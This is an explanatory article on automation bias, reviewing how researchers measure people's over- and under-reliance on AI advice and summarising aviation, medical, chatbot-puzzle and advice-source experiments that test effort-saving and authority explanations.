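# Automation bias: why people defer to AI over other people and over their own doubts

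## What automation bias is and how it is measured

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's output and discount information that contradicts it. For example, a physician suspects that a lump on a scan is malignant. She then reads that the hospital's diagnostic software has classified it as benign, so she drops her suspicion and sends the patient home. If the software is wrong, the patient leaves with a cancer that the physician would have caught on her own. The contradicting information here was the physician's own doubt, but it can also be a reading on a second instrument or a colleague's objection.

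The term "automation bias" comes from aviation research of the 1990s. Kathleen Mosier, who worked with NASA's Ames Research Center, and Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, used it for the habit of treating automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". In other words, people follow the machine as a rule of thumb instead of looking for evidence and weighing it. Industry and regulators had brought automated aids into cockpits to reduce human error, and power plants and hospitals were following. Skitka argued in *Automation*, the final report to NASA on this work, that the aids also create new kinds of error and new occasions for making them. In her simulated-flight experiment, participants with an aid performed better overall than those without one, but worse on the few events that the aid missed, so she did not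 conclude that people would do better without aids.

### Errors of commission and omission

In Skitka's definition, people make a commission error when they follow an automated instruction or warning without checking it against other available information, or even though that information contradicts it. They make an omission error when they miss a problem because the system did not detect it. The physician who accepted the label "benign" made a commission error. She would have made an omission error if the software was supposed to circle suspicious spots, circled none, and she therefore never looked at the corner of the scan where the lump was.

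Commission errors are more useful than omission errors for studying why people give up an opinion they already hold. In an omission error, the person usually has no doubt to suppress because nothing has drawn their attention to the problem. People make commission errors in two ways. Some act on the machine's output without checking anything else, while others check, see the contradiction and decide that the machine must be right. Both are recorded as the same error, but a reminder to check would help only the people who had not checked.

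Automation bias overlaps with complacency, which means monitoring a system too little. Researchers long treated the two separately, but *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review, joins them in one model. In that model, complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. A pilot who is busy with the radio and misses an engine fault because no warning light came on has made an omission error that could be called either complacency or automation bias. Complacency does not describe the physician, who had studied the scan closely and formed a view of it.

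Bias is harder to distinguish from justified trust. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) treats trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour. A customer may distrust her bank adviser and still follow the advice because it seems her best option. The paper also separates random errors from errors with a pattern that a person could recognise. If a system's errors are random, so that nothing in a case gives them away, a person does best by always following a system that is better than she is on average and never following one that is worse. She will sometimes accept a wrong answer from the better system without having made a mistake of judgement. If the errors have a recognisable pattern, she can do better by judging case by case, and researchers can ask whether she gave up a good answer that she had reason to keep. A single accepted error doesn't show whether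 someone is biased, so researchers need many cases from the same person, and they need to know what she thought before she saw the machine's answer.

### The advice-taking experiment

Psychologists already had a suitable design, called the judge-advisor system, from research on human advice. The "judge", who must make the decision, first answers alone, then sees advice from the "advisor" and gives a final answer. When the advisor is an AI, researchers can see whether the judge changed her answer, in which direction, and whether the change improved it.

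Schemmer and colleagues derived two measures from it. Both leave aside the cases in which the person and the AI agreed from the start, because a person who repeats her own answer after the AI has confirmed it could be relying on either. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers the cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right:

RAIR = cases in which the person switched to the right answer ÷ all cases in which the person was first wrong and the AI right

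Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers the cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong:

RSR = cases in which the person kept the right answer ÷ all cases in which the person was first right and the AI wrong

RAIR and RSR each run from 0 to 1. A low RAIR means a person rejects good advice (under-reliance), and a low RSR means they accept bad advice (over-reliance). A person who scored 1 on both would have resolved every conflict correctly. Schemmer and colleagues regard that as a theoretical limit because nobody can detect random errors.

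Suppose a doctor judges whether each of 100 scans shows a fracture. Her first answer is right in 70 cases, and the AI's is right in 80.

| Doctor's first answer | AI's answer | Cases | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 56 | 56 |
| Wrong | Right | 24 | 18 |
| Right | Wrong | 14 | 7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 6 | 0 |
| Total | | 100 | 81 |

Her RAIR is 18 ÷ 24 = 0.75 and her RSR is 7 ÷ 14 = 0.5. The advice raised her number of right answers from 70 to 81. If she had resolved all 38 conflicts correctly, she would have had 94.

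Whether this doctor relies on the AI appropriately depends on the standard. Schemmer and colleagues propose to call reliance appropriate whenever the person with the AI outperforms both the person alone and the AI alone. The doctor meets this standard, since she scores 81 with the AI, compared with 70 alone and 80 for the AI alone. But she also gave up a correct diagnosis for seven patients, half of the cases in which the AI contradicted her correct answer. A hospital that looks only at accuracy would be satisfied with her despite these errors.

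Schemmer and colleagues tried the measures on 200 people recruited online, who had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Each participant judged 16 reviews, answering before and after seeing the AI's verdict, and earned 12 cents for every correct decision on top of a base payment. The classifier was 86% accurate, but the researchers chose the reviews so that it was right on only half of them. Among the 100 participants who saw the verdict without an explanation, RAIR was about 0.30 and RSR about 0.72. They mostly kept their own answers, and under-reliance was much more common than over-reliance. Their accuracy was 55.5% before the advice and 53.9% after it. This is weak evidence about how people treat a good AI, because the participants did little better than chance on their own, nobody had told them how accurate the classifier was, and the advice they saw was no better than chance.

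For numerical judgements researchers use a different measure, the weight of advice:

Weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

If a doctor expects a patient to stay in hospital for 10 days, the AI estimates 20 and the doctor settles on 15, the weight of advice is (15 − 10) ÷ (20 − 10) = 0.5. The weight is 0 if she ignores the advice and 1 if she adopts it. It is undefined when the advice equals her first answer, because the formula then divides by zero. RAIR and RSR also exclude cases of initial agreement. The weight measures how far a person moved towards the advice, but not whether she was right to move. Researchers can use it to compare sources by presenting identical advice as an algorithm's or as a person's. They call it algorithm appreciation when people give more weight to advice labelled as an algorithm's, and algorithm aversion when people prefer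 human judgement, typically after seeing the algorithm err.

### Why agreement with the AI cannot show bias

Many studies report how often people's final answers match the AI's, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) calls the agreement fraction. It is the easiest figure to collect because it doesn't require a first answer, but it cannot show bias. The doctor in the example ends up agreeing with the AI in 87 of her 100 cases, of which 74 are right and 13 wrong. A colleague judges the same scans without opening the AI's report. He is right in 81 cases, and his answers happen to match the AI's in 87, again 74 right and 13 wrong. Their final answers alone don't distinguish the two doctors, even though the AI changed her mind 25 times, seven times for the worse, and never influenced him. Recording their first answers reveals the difference, since his RAIR is 0 and his RSR is 1.

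Counting only the matches with wrong advice still mixes over-reliance with people's own mistakes. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compares common scoring methods, of which the traditional one counts every final answer that matches wrong advice as over-reliance, even if the person had given the same answer before seeing the advice. Both doctors would score 13 such errors out of a possible 20, although six of hers and all of his were mistakes they had made before seeing the advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), which reviews measures based on agreement, observes that if alignment with the AI is the only measure, any rise in alignment will look like better reliance, whatever the quality of the advice.

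The share of disagreements in which the person switches to the AI's answer, which *Knowing About Knowing* calls the switch fraction, is more informative. For the first doctor it is 25 out of 38, or 66%. To judge whether a fraction like that is too high, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, compare the person with a rational decision-maker who has the same information. They point out that the usual ways of judging reliance lead to contradictory conclusions. People with an AI often do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they follow it too little. Yet researchers who go through the same experiments error by error find that most of the loss came from accepting wrong advice, which suggests that people follow the AI too much.

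The doctor's case shows how both can seem true. If nothing in the scans helps her tell the AI's mistakes from her own, a rational doctor would follow the AI every time, because it is right in 24 of their 38 disagreements. Her rate of 66% is then under-reliance, even though she accepted seven wrong answers. If the scans do contain enough to tell the mistakes apart, a rational doctor would follow the AI in exactly those 24 cases, or 63%, and end with 94 right answers. Our doctor followed it about as often as she should have, but not always in the right cases. An ideal judge who had to side with the AI 25 times, as she did, would still get 93 right. So of the 13 answers that separate her from the rational doctor, one comes from how often she deferred and 12 come from when. Guo and colleagues call the larger part discrimination loss. This doctor needs help seeing which of the AI's answers to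 doubt, and telling her to trust it less would do little good.

The design requires people to commit to an answer before they see the advice, and Guo and colleagues explicitly assume that the person has a prediction of her own. But people often ask a chatbot a question before they have formed any view, so they have no first answer to keep or abandon. Writing an answer down may also make people more attached to it. Because every trial includes advice, the experiment cannot produce the omission errors that occur when an alarm fails to sound. To count those, researchers have to compare how people with and without an aid respond to the same events, as Skitka did.

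### Two kinds of influence

Social psychologists distinguish between informational and normative influence when someone changes her answer after hearing another person's. Informational influence changes what she believes, because she treats the other answer as evidence from someone who may know better. Normative influence can lead her to agree in public while privately keeping her own opinion, because she fears that disagreeing will bring disapproval, delay or blame.

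Software cannot be offended, so any normative pressure to defer to AI comes mainly from the people around the system, such as a manager who asks for a written justification each time an employee overrides it. The hotel-review experiment had almost no such pressure, because its participants were anonymous, answered alone and earned money for being right. Results from such experiments therefore mostly concern informational influence and may understate how often people defer at work.

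### The evidence in summary, and four explanations

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a synthesis written with guidance from more than 100 experts, treat automation bias as one of the risks that AI poses to human autonomy. They cite older evidence of both omission and commission errors from aviation and monitoring tasks with non-AI systems. They also find evidence of the bias in AI-assisted decision-making, including medical diagnosis, and report a growing number of studies of generative AI. In one, people who wrote with a chatbot's help shifted towards the model's opinions, both in the text and in their own beliefs. Bengio, Clare and colleagues give no general rate for the bias, but write that its size and persistence appear to vary with the task, the interface and how far people have to answer for their decisions. They also note that researchers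 have little access to records of real use and few studies that follow people over time.

In one experiment, 2,784 participants worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions, some of which were wrong. Participants corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, and those with a more favourable attitude to AI also corrected fewer. It is harder to tell whether attitudes caused the difference, because participants already held them before the experiment. The two results suggest different reasons for deferring to AI, and the wider literature describes four such reasons.

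The simplest explanation for automation bias is that checking takes effort, and people who already have an answer tend not to do it. Another is that people regard the machine as an authority, so when it contradicts them they conclude that they, or their colleagues, must be mistaken. Others hold that deferring is often reasonable, because a person who follows a system with a better record than her own will be right more often, even though she will accept some of its errors. The last explanation is that people in institutions may doubt the AI but still follow it, because deadlines, rules and the fear of blame leave them little room to act on their doubt.

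## The view that people defer to save effort

The view that people defer to save effort extends the older idea in psychology that people are "cognitive misers" who avoid hard thinking when a rule of thumb will do. This view doesn't require people to admire the machine or fear contradicting it. For example, someone at the end of a long shift may accept an answer from software they consider mediocre.

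A check is worth making when its expected benefit exceeds its cost:

p × d × L > c

Checking is worthwhile when p × d × L is greater than c, where p is the probability that the system is wrong, d is the chance that a check would reveal the error, L is the loss the error would cause and c is the effort of checking. Suppose a clerk uses software that reads amounts from invoices and gets 2 in 100 wrong. A check takes one minute and reveals 8 errors out of 10, and an error that slips through takes 30 minutes to repair. Each check saves 0.02 × 0.8 × 30 = 0.48 minutes on average, which is less than the minute it takes. If the software got 5 in 100 wrong, a check would save 1.2 minutes on average and the clerk should make it. She therefore has less reason to check more accurate software, and is less likely to catch the errors it does make.

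If people weigh effort in this way, they should correct a system less often when correcting it takes more work. The annotation experiment with 2,784 participants fits this prediction, although the extra work in that experiment was in fixing a wrong suggestion, not in finding it.

### How a ready answer ends the search

People can also save effort without deciding to. A pilot, for example, might hear a bang and smell smoke. Without a computer, she would read her gauges to find out which engine had failed. But her computer reports a fire in engine 1, so she has no reason to read them, and she misses that they show engine 1 is normal and engine 2 is failing. The only evidence she has seen supports the computer, so she has no doubt to suppress and is more confident than she would have been after reading the gauges.

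These two versions of the view lead to different predictions. If people knowingly skip checks, they should check more when errors have worse consequences for them, and they should realise that their answers are unverified. If their doubts never form, they will feel sure of their answers, and a reward for accuracy will help only if it makes them look at cases they had no reason to suspect.

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey developed the second version in their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. In their model, people pay less attention to the raw data when a system has long been reliable, when they are inclined to rely on machines and when other tasks compete for their attention. They look at the data less often, or look without taking it in. If the system is right, nothing goes wrong, so they learn that they can do without the check and become less likely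 to make it next time. If the system is wrong, they make an omission or commission error, and noticing the failure makes them more watchful again.

One experiment on diagnosing faults compared an aid that gave a wrong answer with an aid that stopped working. People whose aid stopped working took longer and were somewhat less accurate, but accuracy fell much more among those given a wrong answer. This is consistent with people searching for an answer only when they don't already have one.

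### The simulated-flight experiments

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people who did a monitoring task with an automated aid to people who did it without one. Skitka describes the experiment more fully in her report to NASA. Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever they passed a marker on a map or a gauge entered its red zone, which happened 100 times in all. Half of the students had an aid that announced these events and told them which button to press. The researchers warned them that the aid could be wrong but that the map and gauges were always right. The students could check any message by glancing at the map or gauges on the same screen.

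Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other events, the aid gave an instruction that the map or gauges contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions. Only one student followed none, and 23% followed all six. Over all 100 events, students with the aid gave 88.7 correct responses, compared with 83.7 for those without it. The published abstract's statement that participants without the aid did better therefore holds only for the events the aid missed.

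The students underestimated how many events the aid announced. They put the figure at about 81%, when it was 94%. Those who thought it gave more wrong instructions made fewer errors of both kinds, as the formula predicts for people who expect a system to fail. Students who felt that the aid let them hand off responsibility for monitoring made more errors.

It is less clear that they saved effort. Students with the aid found the task as difficult as those without it, reported trying as hard, and tracked the target no better. However, the questionnaire asked how hard they had tried to track well and respond quickly, but not about checking the aid.

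In a second experiment, Skitka tried to get 144 students to check an automated aid's instructions. She told some that they could verify the instructions and others that they must. A third group learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half of the students also saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction, and some worked in pairs. None of these measures reduced omission errors. Students told that they could verify averaged 3.84 commission errors out of six, and those told that they must averaged 3.31, a difference that could be chance. Those who had learned about the errors averaged 2.59. The lesson thus prevented about a third of the commission errors without making checking easier, perhaps because it led students to expect more mistakes from the aid. The effort of checking may still explain why the order to verify achieved so little, since the order didn't reduce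 that effort.

These experiments could not show whether students had overlooked the gauges or had read them and believed the aid instead. To find out, Skitka gave 200 students written scenarios that told them what both sources reported. In one, a pilot's computer reports a fire in engine 1 while the gauges show engine 2 failing. Students chose which engine to shut down under different conditions, such as when the computer was right 50% of the time, the gauges were right 80% of the time, and the nearest airport was far away. A student who always followed the computer scored +1, and one who always followed the gauges scored −1. The average was 0.01 in this scenario, −0.01 in one about a car and 0.04 in one about a nuclear power plant.

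Skitka concluded that people make commission errors because they fail to look at other evidence, rather than because they discount it after seeing it. Among the early experiments, this is the best evidence for the effort view, because the bias disappeared when people no longer had to search. But students in these scenarios also had no second task, and they were given percentages for how far to believe each source, which a real pilot has to judge for herself. Although the bias disappeared on average, students' scores in the aircraft scenario clustered around −0.33 and +0.33, so some leaned towards the gauges and others towards the computer.

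The scenarios also showed a preference for acting over doing nothing. In the power-plant scenario, students leaned towards the computer when it recommended a shutdown (0.36) and towards the gauges when the gauges indicated one (−0.38). The aid in the flight experiments usually recommended an action when the gauges gave no reason for one, so some of the students' commission errors may have come from this preference and had little to do with automation.

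Results from professional pilots are harder to explain as a simple failure to look. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues gave pilots of computerised aircraft simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. When the pilots explained their decisions afterwards, they were likely to "remember" expected signs that had not been there. A pilot with such a memory doesn't know that she skipped a check, which fits the version of the view in which doubt never forms. However, she may have filled in the memory only when asked to explain her decision. Pilots who felt accountable for their performance double-checked more and made fewer errors, but the researchers' attempts to make pilots accountable had no significant effect. Careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable.

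### Experiments with an optional chatbot

The aid in the flight experiments displayed its messages automatically, but people usually choose when to consult a chatbot. Shaw and Nave (2026) gave participants this choice in three preregistered experiments, reported in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. Together with a small online replication, the experiments had 1,372 participants and 9,593 trials.

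Psychologists often divide thinking into System 1, which is fast and intuitive, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. Shaw and Nave add System 3, the artificial cognition that a person consults outside her own head. They call it cognitive offloading when she uses System 3 to support her own reasoning, as she might use a calculator, and cognitive surrender when she adopts its answer as her own with minimal scrutiny. They argue that a fluent, confident answer from System 3 can keep System 2 from starting, but that surrender may be sensible when the system is better than the person.

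Shaw and Nave gave participants seven puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. The study used reworded puzzles and placed a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o, beside each one. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation each time. Participants could ask it as much as they liked or ignore it.

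In the first experiment, held in a laboratory, 121 people worked without the chatbot and 238 had access to it. Those with access consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People with access were 25 percentage points more accurate than those without it on puzzles where the chatbot was right, and about 14 points less accurate where it was wrong (the abstract gives 15).

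Participants with access to the chatbot also rated their confidence higher, at 77% on average compared with 65% for those working alone, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Their confidence did not fall significantly as the number of wrong answers rose. In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave asked about confidence after every puzzle and found that people were about as confident when the chatbot had been set to give wrong answers as when it had been set to give right ones.

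The second experiment tested time pressure on 485 people. Everyone could use the chatbot for all but one puzzle, and about half had only 30 seconds per puzzle. On the puzzle without the chatbot, the time limit reduced accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. Among people who consulted the chatbot at least twice, accuracy under the time limit was 71.3% when the chatbot was right and 12.1% when it was wrong.

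The third experiment had 450 participants. About half earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each question they answered correctly, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. This group rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% for the other participants. They also followed its right answers slightly more often (92.2% compared with 87.6%), so general suspicion of the chatbot does not explain why they rejected more of its wrong answers.

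| Group | Accuracy without chatbot | Accuracy when chatbot was right | Accuracy when chatbot was wrong | Share of wrong answers followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 79.8% |
| Third experiment, no bonus or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 80.0% |
| Third experiment, bonus and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 57.7% |

The accuracy figures include puzzles where participants had the chatbot but didn't use it. The last column includes only puzzles where they used it.

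Dolan (2026), in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds*, reports that people followed about 80% of the chatbot's wrong answers, a figure from the first experiment. Across all three experiments, participants who consulted the chatbot and got a wrong answer followed it 73.2% of the time. They rejected it and answered correctly 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but still answered wrongly 7.1% of the time.

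Shaw and Nave did not record what participants would have answered before consulting the chatbot, so these percentages don't measure how often it changed someone's mind. Many people would have given its wrong answer on their own. Random assignment in the first experiment allows a rough correction. The wrong chatbot lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points across all puzzles, but participants consulted it on only 52.8% of them. If it had no effect when they didn't consult it, it led to about 27 fewer right answers for every 100 puzzles on which they did (14.3 ÷ 0.528). They followed its wrong answer on about 80 of those 100, so in most of these cases they would probably have been wrong anyway.

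### How much of this effort explains

In the third experiment, people who received feedback and a bonus for accuracy rejected twice as many wrong chatbot answers as people who received neither. This seems to support the effort view, but the bonus group had also become much better at solving the puzzles alone, and someone who can solve a puzzle is more likely to notice a wrong answer to it. Wrong chatbot answers reduced accuracy from 64.2% to 45.5% with the bonus and feedback, and from 42.4% to 30.7% without them. Both groups therefore lost a little over a quarter of the right answers they would have given alone. The figures for unaided accuracy are imprecise because they rest on one puzzle per person, but they don't suggest that the chatbot's errors did proportionately less damage when people had a reason to try harder.

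Accuracy without the chatbot jumped when people were given the bonus and feedback, so these evidently did make them think harder. This weakens one possible defense of the effort view, that 20 cents and a lottery ticket are too little to make anyone think hard. Shaw and Nave tested the bonus and feedback only together, so it is unclear which helped. The feedback also revealed some of the chatbot's mistakes, which could have made people trust it less without making them more willing to work. Even in this group, more than a third of the answers given without a chatbot were wrong, so some participants who accepted the chatbot's wrong answers may have tried to check them and failed.

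Shaw and Nave also tested time pressure, expecting people in a hurry to rely more on the chatbot. But people with a time limit consulted it slightly less often (on 49.9% of puzzles, compared with 53.9% without the limit) and followed about the same share of its wrong answers (72.3%, compared with 74.6%). Asking the chatbot also takes time, which may have offset any time it saved. In their pooled analysis, Shaw and Nave report that time pressure increased surrender relative to offloading, but this was mainly because fewer people who rejected a wrong answer found the right one in time.

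The confidence ratings count against the view that people deliberately defer to save effort. These participants were more sure of their answers, whereas people who knew they had skipped a check would have reason to be less sure. The ratings better fit Parasuraman and Manzey's model, in which people never see the evidence that would have made them doubt.

Shaw and Nave measured participants' need for cognition, which is how much they enjoy effortful thinking. If people defer to avoid effort, this trait should strongly affect how much they defer. In the first experiment, people who scored high on it used the chatbot less, but once they had consulted it, they were not reliably better at rejecting its wrong answers. Fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, did predict rejection in that experiment, as did low trust in AI. In the pooled data, the gap in participants' accuracy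 between when the chatbot was right and when it was wrong widened sharply with trust (odds ratio 2.81 for each standard deviation). It narrowed slightly with need for cognition (0.83) and somewhat more with fluid intelligence (0.69). Participants rated their trust after the puzzles, so having relied on the chatbot may have raised their ratings.

Shaw and Nave deny that surrender is "mere effort saving". They argue that people treat fluent, confident answers as authoritative and therefore examine them less. Their result for trust is consistent with this explanation, but their experiments cannot confirm it because they did not vary how fluent or confident the chatbot sounded.

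### Whether cognitive surrender is a new phenomenon

According to Shaw and Nave, automation bias refers to particular errors of omission and commission, whereas cognitive surrender is a broader dependence in which people stop deliberating and may come to regard the AI's reasoning as their own. The two are closer than this distinction suggests, because Mosier and Skitka originally defined automation bias as a habit of thought and not just a type of error. Shaw and Nave also measure surrender mainly by whether people follow a wrong answer that the puzzle itself contradicts, and doing so is a commission error in the older sense.

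Shaw and Nave's term "surrender" covers some cases that "automation bias" leaves out. It includes people who accept a right answer without thought and people who consult the chatbot before forming a view. The experiments cannot identify these people, however, because Shaw and Nave infer surrender from the final answer. They count someone who examined the chatbot's explanation carefully and found it convincing as having surrendered, and someone who ignored the explanation and solved the puzzle alone as having offloaded.

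In *Before You Think*, Bergamaschi Ganapini, Chiriatti and colleagues (2026) argue that the three-system theory faces significant challenges as currently framed, and they prefer a rival account called System 0. All four of them helped propose System 0 in 2024, so they have a stake in the dispute. The experiments found that people's accuracy followed the chatbot's, and that result holds whichever account is right.

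### From puzzles to ordinary decisions

Shaw told Dolan that the experiments are "a clean demonstration" of surrender but don't cover all the ways people use AI. The puzzles are unusual because the wrong answer is tempting before any machine suggests it. When the chatbot gave that answer, it confirmed the participant's intuition and removed the sense of conflict that might have made her think again. When an AI misreads a scan or invents a court case, its answer may contradict what the user expects, which could make her more likely to notice the error. Participants also had little to lose, and they used the chatbot for only a few minutes, too briefly to learn much about its weaknesses.

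The puzzles probably understate the problem in another respect, because a participant could check the chatbot's answer in her head in less than a minute. A lawyer checking a chatbot's summary of a long contract has to read the contract, which is the work she hoped to avoid. If effort is an important cause of deference, she should accept more wrong answers than the participants did, unless the higher stakes persuade her to read it. Shaw and Nave did not vary how much work a check took, so their results do not test that prediction.

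## The view that people treat the AI as an authority

Another explanation is that people defer to an AI because they see it much as they might see a senior consultant, who knows more than they do, judges objectively and has nothing to gain by misleading them. For example, a junior doctor may drop her diagnosis when the software contradicts it, even though she has already examined the patient thoroughly and deferring would save her no work.

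The most direct test of this view is to give people identical advice and vary only what they are told about its source. A trusted label could also lead people to check the advice less, which is consistent with the effort view. But only the authority view predicts that the label will make people give up an answer they have already worked out.

### What people believe about machines

S. Shyam Sundar, a communication researcher at Pennsylvania State University, coined the term "machine heuristic" for the rule of thumb that machines are more objective and accurate than people. Users who notice they are dealing with a machine may apply the rule without asking how well that machine performs. For example, a job applicant who would suspect human interviewers of favouritism might accept a program's score as fair, even if the program learned from those interviewers' past decisions.

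*Understanding Collaboration between Professional Designers and Decision-making AI* (2025) reports similar beliefs among designers who used AdScoreAI, a model that predicts how well an advertisement will perform. One designer called machines "less arbitrary" than people because they work from data rather than preferences. Another, comparing themselves with AI, said, "I trust myself less". But one said they trusted the AI only when an advertisement did well.

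People can draw opposite conclusions from the same facts about AI. In *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025), some respondents thought an AI could know more than any single expert because it had learned from more databases. Another respondent trusted AI less than they trusted a professional because it had learned from online sources that were not all factual. Yet another said an AI label made them read the information more critically.

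In the early 2000s, Mary Dzindolet and colleagues studied a related belief, the expectation that automation is nearly perfect. Their participants looked for a camouflaged soldier in photographs and, before seeing either aid perform, expected an automated aid to do better than a human one. This expectation can lead people to rely on a machine too much at first and too little later. They follow it readily until they see it fail. The error then surprises them more than a colleague's would, because they expect colleagues to make occasional mistakes. They may then trust the machine less than an equally accurate person, which is one way algorithm aversion can develop. This kind of authority should therefore last longest where users rarely find out that the system was wrong.

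### Fluent writing as a sign of expertise

A chatbot may also seem expert because of how it writes. The warning lights and gauges of older automation gave no such impression. Between people, a confident and detailed answer is some evidence of knowledge. A mechanic who knows what is wrong with a car can name the part, while one who doesn't is more likely to hesitate. A language model can write an equally smooth and specific answer whether it is right or wrong, so people who judge the answer by how it sounds will be misled. Developers who train chatbots to express uncertainty are trying to make confidence a useful sign of knowledge again.

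Shaw and Nave used this idea to explain cognitive surrender but did not test it. *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026) tests the effect of the writing separately from that of its label, and gives only limited support to the idea that AI prose impresses people. When all the advice was labeled "Expert", participants found expert-style advice more readable than AI advice (d = 0.57) and peer-style advice more readable still (d = 0.74). The statistic d is the difference between two averages in standard deviations, and researchers usually call 0.5 a medium effect. However, readability is not the same as apparent expertise, since a text can be hard to read and still impress people.

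The labels had a clearer effect. Participants rated the quality of AI advice higher when it was labelled as written by an "Expert" than when it had no label (d = 0.47). Relabelling expert-style advice made comparatively little difference. These were ratings, however, and people don't always act on the advice they rate highest.

### Why one's own doubt loses

In the 1990s, John Lee and Neville Moray developed an influential account of how trust in automation turns into reliance on it. They had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant and choose between controlling it by hand and leaving it to an automatic controller. People tended to hand over control when their trust in the automation exceeded their confidence in themselves, and to take it back when their self-confidence was greater. Two people who trust a machine equally may therefore rely on it to different degrees if one is more self-confident.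 *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) likewise attributes over-reliance to a user's lack of confidence or to a system that seems more intelligent than the user.

Lee and Moray's account also suggests why seeing a contradiction may not help. Suppose a physician believes she is right about 80% of lumps and the software about 95%. She judges a lump malignant and the software classifies it as benign, so one of them must be wrong. If neither answer was likelier beforehand and their errors are independent, the chance that the software is right is:

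t(1 − s) ÷ [t(1 − s) + s(1 − t)]

Here t is her trust in the software, 0.95, and s is her confidence in herself, 0.80. The result is 0.19 ÷ 0.23, or about 83%. Nothing on the scan has changed, but her confidence that the lump is malignant falls from 80% to 17% because she takes the disagreement as evidence that she has made a mistake.

The physician may also give up her diagnosis when a colleague agrees with it. If a second physician, whom she also considers 80% accurate, independently judges the lump malignant, by the same reasoning she would still give the software a 54% chance of being right when it disagrees with them both. But if the software is actually right only 70% of the time, it has a 37% chance of being right when it disagrees with her alone, and she should have kept her answer. Her reasoning is sound in each case. The harm comes from overestimating the software's accuracy, which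 the machine heuristic and the expectation of perfection would lead her to do.

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that people can also follow a machine without regarding it as an authority, for example to save time. To test whether people respond to the source itself, researchers have to vary the source.

### Experiments that vary the source

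*Trust and reliance on AI* (Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck, 2024) makes the strongest claim for the authority view. In its interactive experiment, participants' decisions affected their own earnings and those of other people. Merely knowing that advice came from an AI led participants to over-rely on it. They followed it even when it contradicted both the information in front of them and their own assessment, often at a cost to themselves or others. This is close to the junior doctor's case, because the participants had reasons to disagree with the advice but followed it anyway.

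*Preferences for ChatGPT vs. Human Advisers*, a bachelor's thesis by Voorter (2026), describes the task as a financial game in which a player must decide whether to trust another player. According to Voorter, participants in the original version followed advice from ChatGPT more often than advice from people, including experts. Voorter tried a simplified version on 71 participants, nearly all students. Each received 16 pieces of advice under ChatGPT's name and 16 under another participant's, half of them under time pressure. Neither the source (p = .551) nor the time pressure made a significant difference.

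This null result is weak evidence against Klingbeil and colleagues. Voorter had calculated that the study needed at least 104 participants, and had replaced the live opponent with a summary of the opponent's last three moves. Participants also followed the advice only about 41% of the time under either name, when tossing a coin between their two options would have matched it about half the time. When people follow advice so rarely, it is hard to tell which source they prefer.

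*Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence* (Bogert, Schecter and Watson, 2021) reports three preregistered online experiments in which participants worked on problems with a correct answer and received advice from an algorithm, a crowd of peers or both. As the problems became harder, participants relied more on the algorithm relative to the crowd. The pattern held after the researchers accounted for the quality of the advice and for participants' accuracy and skill with numbers.

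Low self-confidence alone would not explain this result, because someone who doubts her own answer has a reason to take advice from either source. She may assume that a problem she finds hard is also hard for other people, but not for a machine. Participants also discounted bad advice more heavily when it was labeled as coming from an algorithm than from a crowd. This fits Dzindolet's idea that people expect automation to be nearly perfect, since an obvious error most reduces trust in a source that people thought would make none.

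Fu and Hanaki (2024), in *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, measured how far people moved their estimates towards ChatGPT's and towards other people's. At the University of Osaka, 87 students read 30 Japanese news articles and estimated what percentage of each article a person had written. An older language model, GPT-2, had written the rest. After giving a first estimate, students saw either an estimate from ChatGPT (GPT-4) or another student's first estimate, and could then revise their own. Their pay depended partly on their accuracy.

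The average weight of advice was 0.592 for ChatGPT and 0.326 for other students. Fu and Hanaki ran further sessions with 133 students in 2025. These included advice from linguists and from students who had taken part earlier.

| Source of advice | Sessions | Average error of the advice | Weight of advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 2023–2024 | 27.9 points | 0.592 |
| Students in the same session | 2023–2024 | 28.1 points | 0.326 |
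| Students from earlier sessions | 2025 | 28.4 points | 0.322 |
| Linguists | 2025 | 30.8 points | 0.551 |
| ChatGPT | 2025 | 27.8 points | 0.505 |

The advice from ChatGPT and from students was about equally accurate on average, but ChatGPT's had much more influence. The label alone may not explain this difference, because each source gave its own estimates, which could have followed different patterns. Students may also have thought that an AI would be especially good at recognising text written by an AI.

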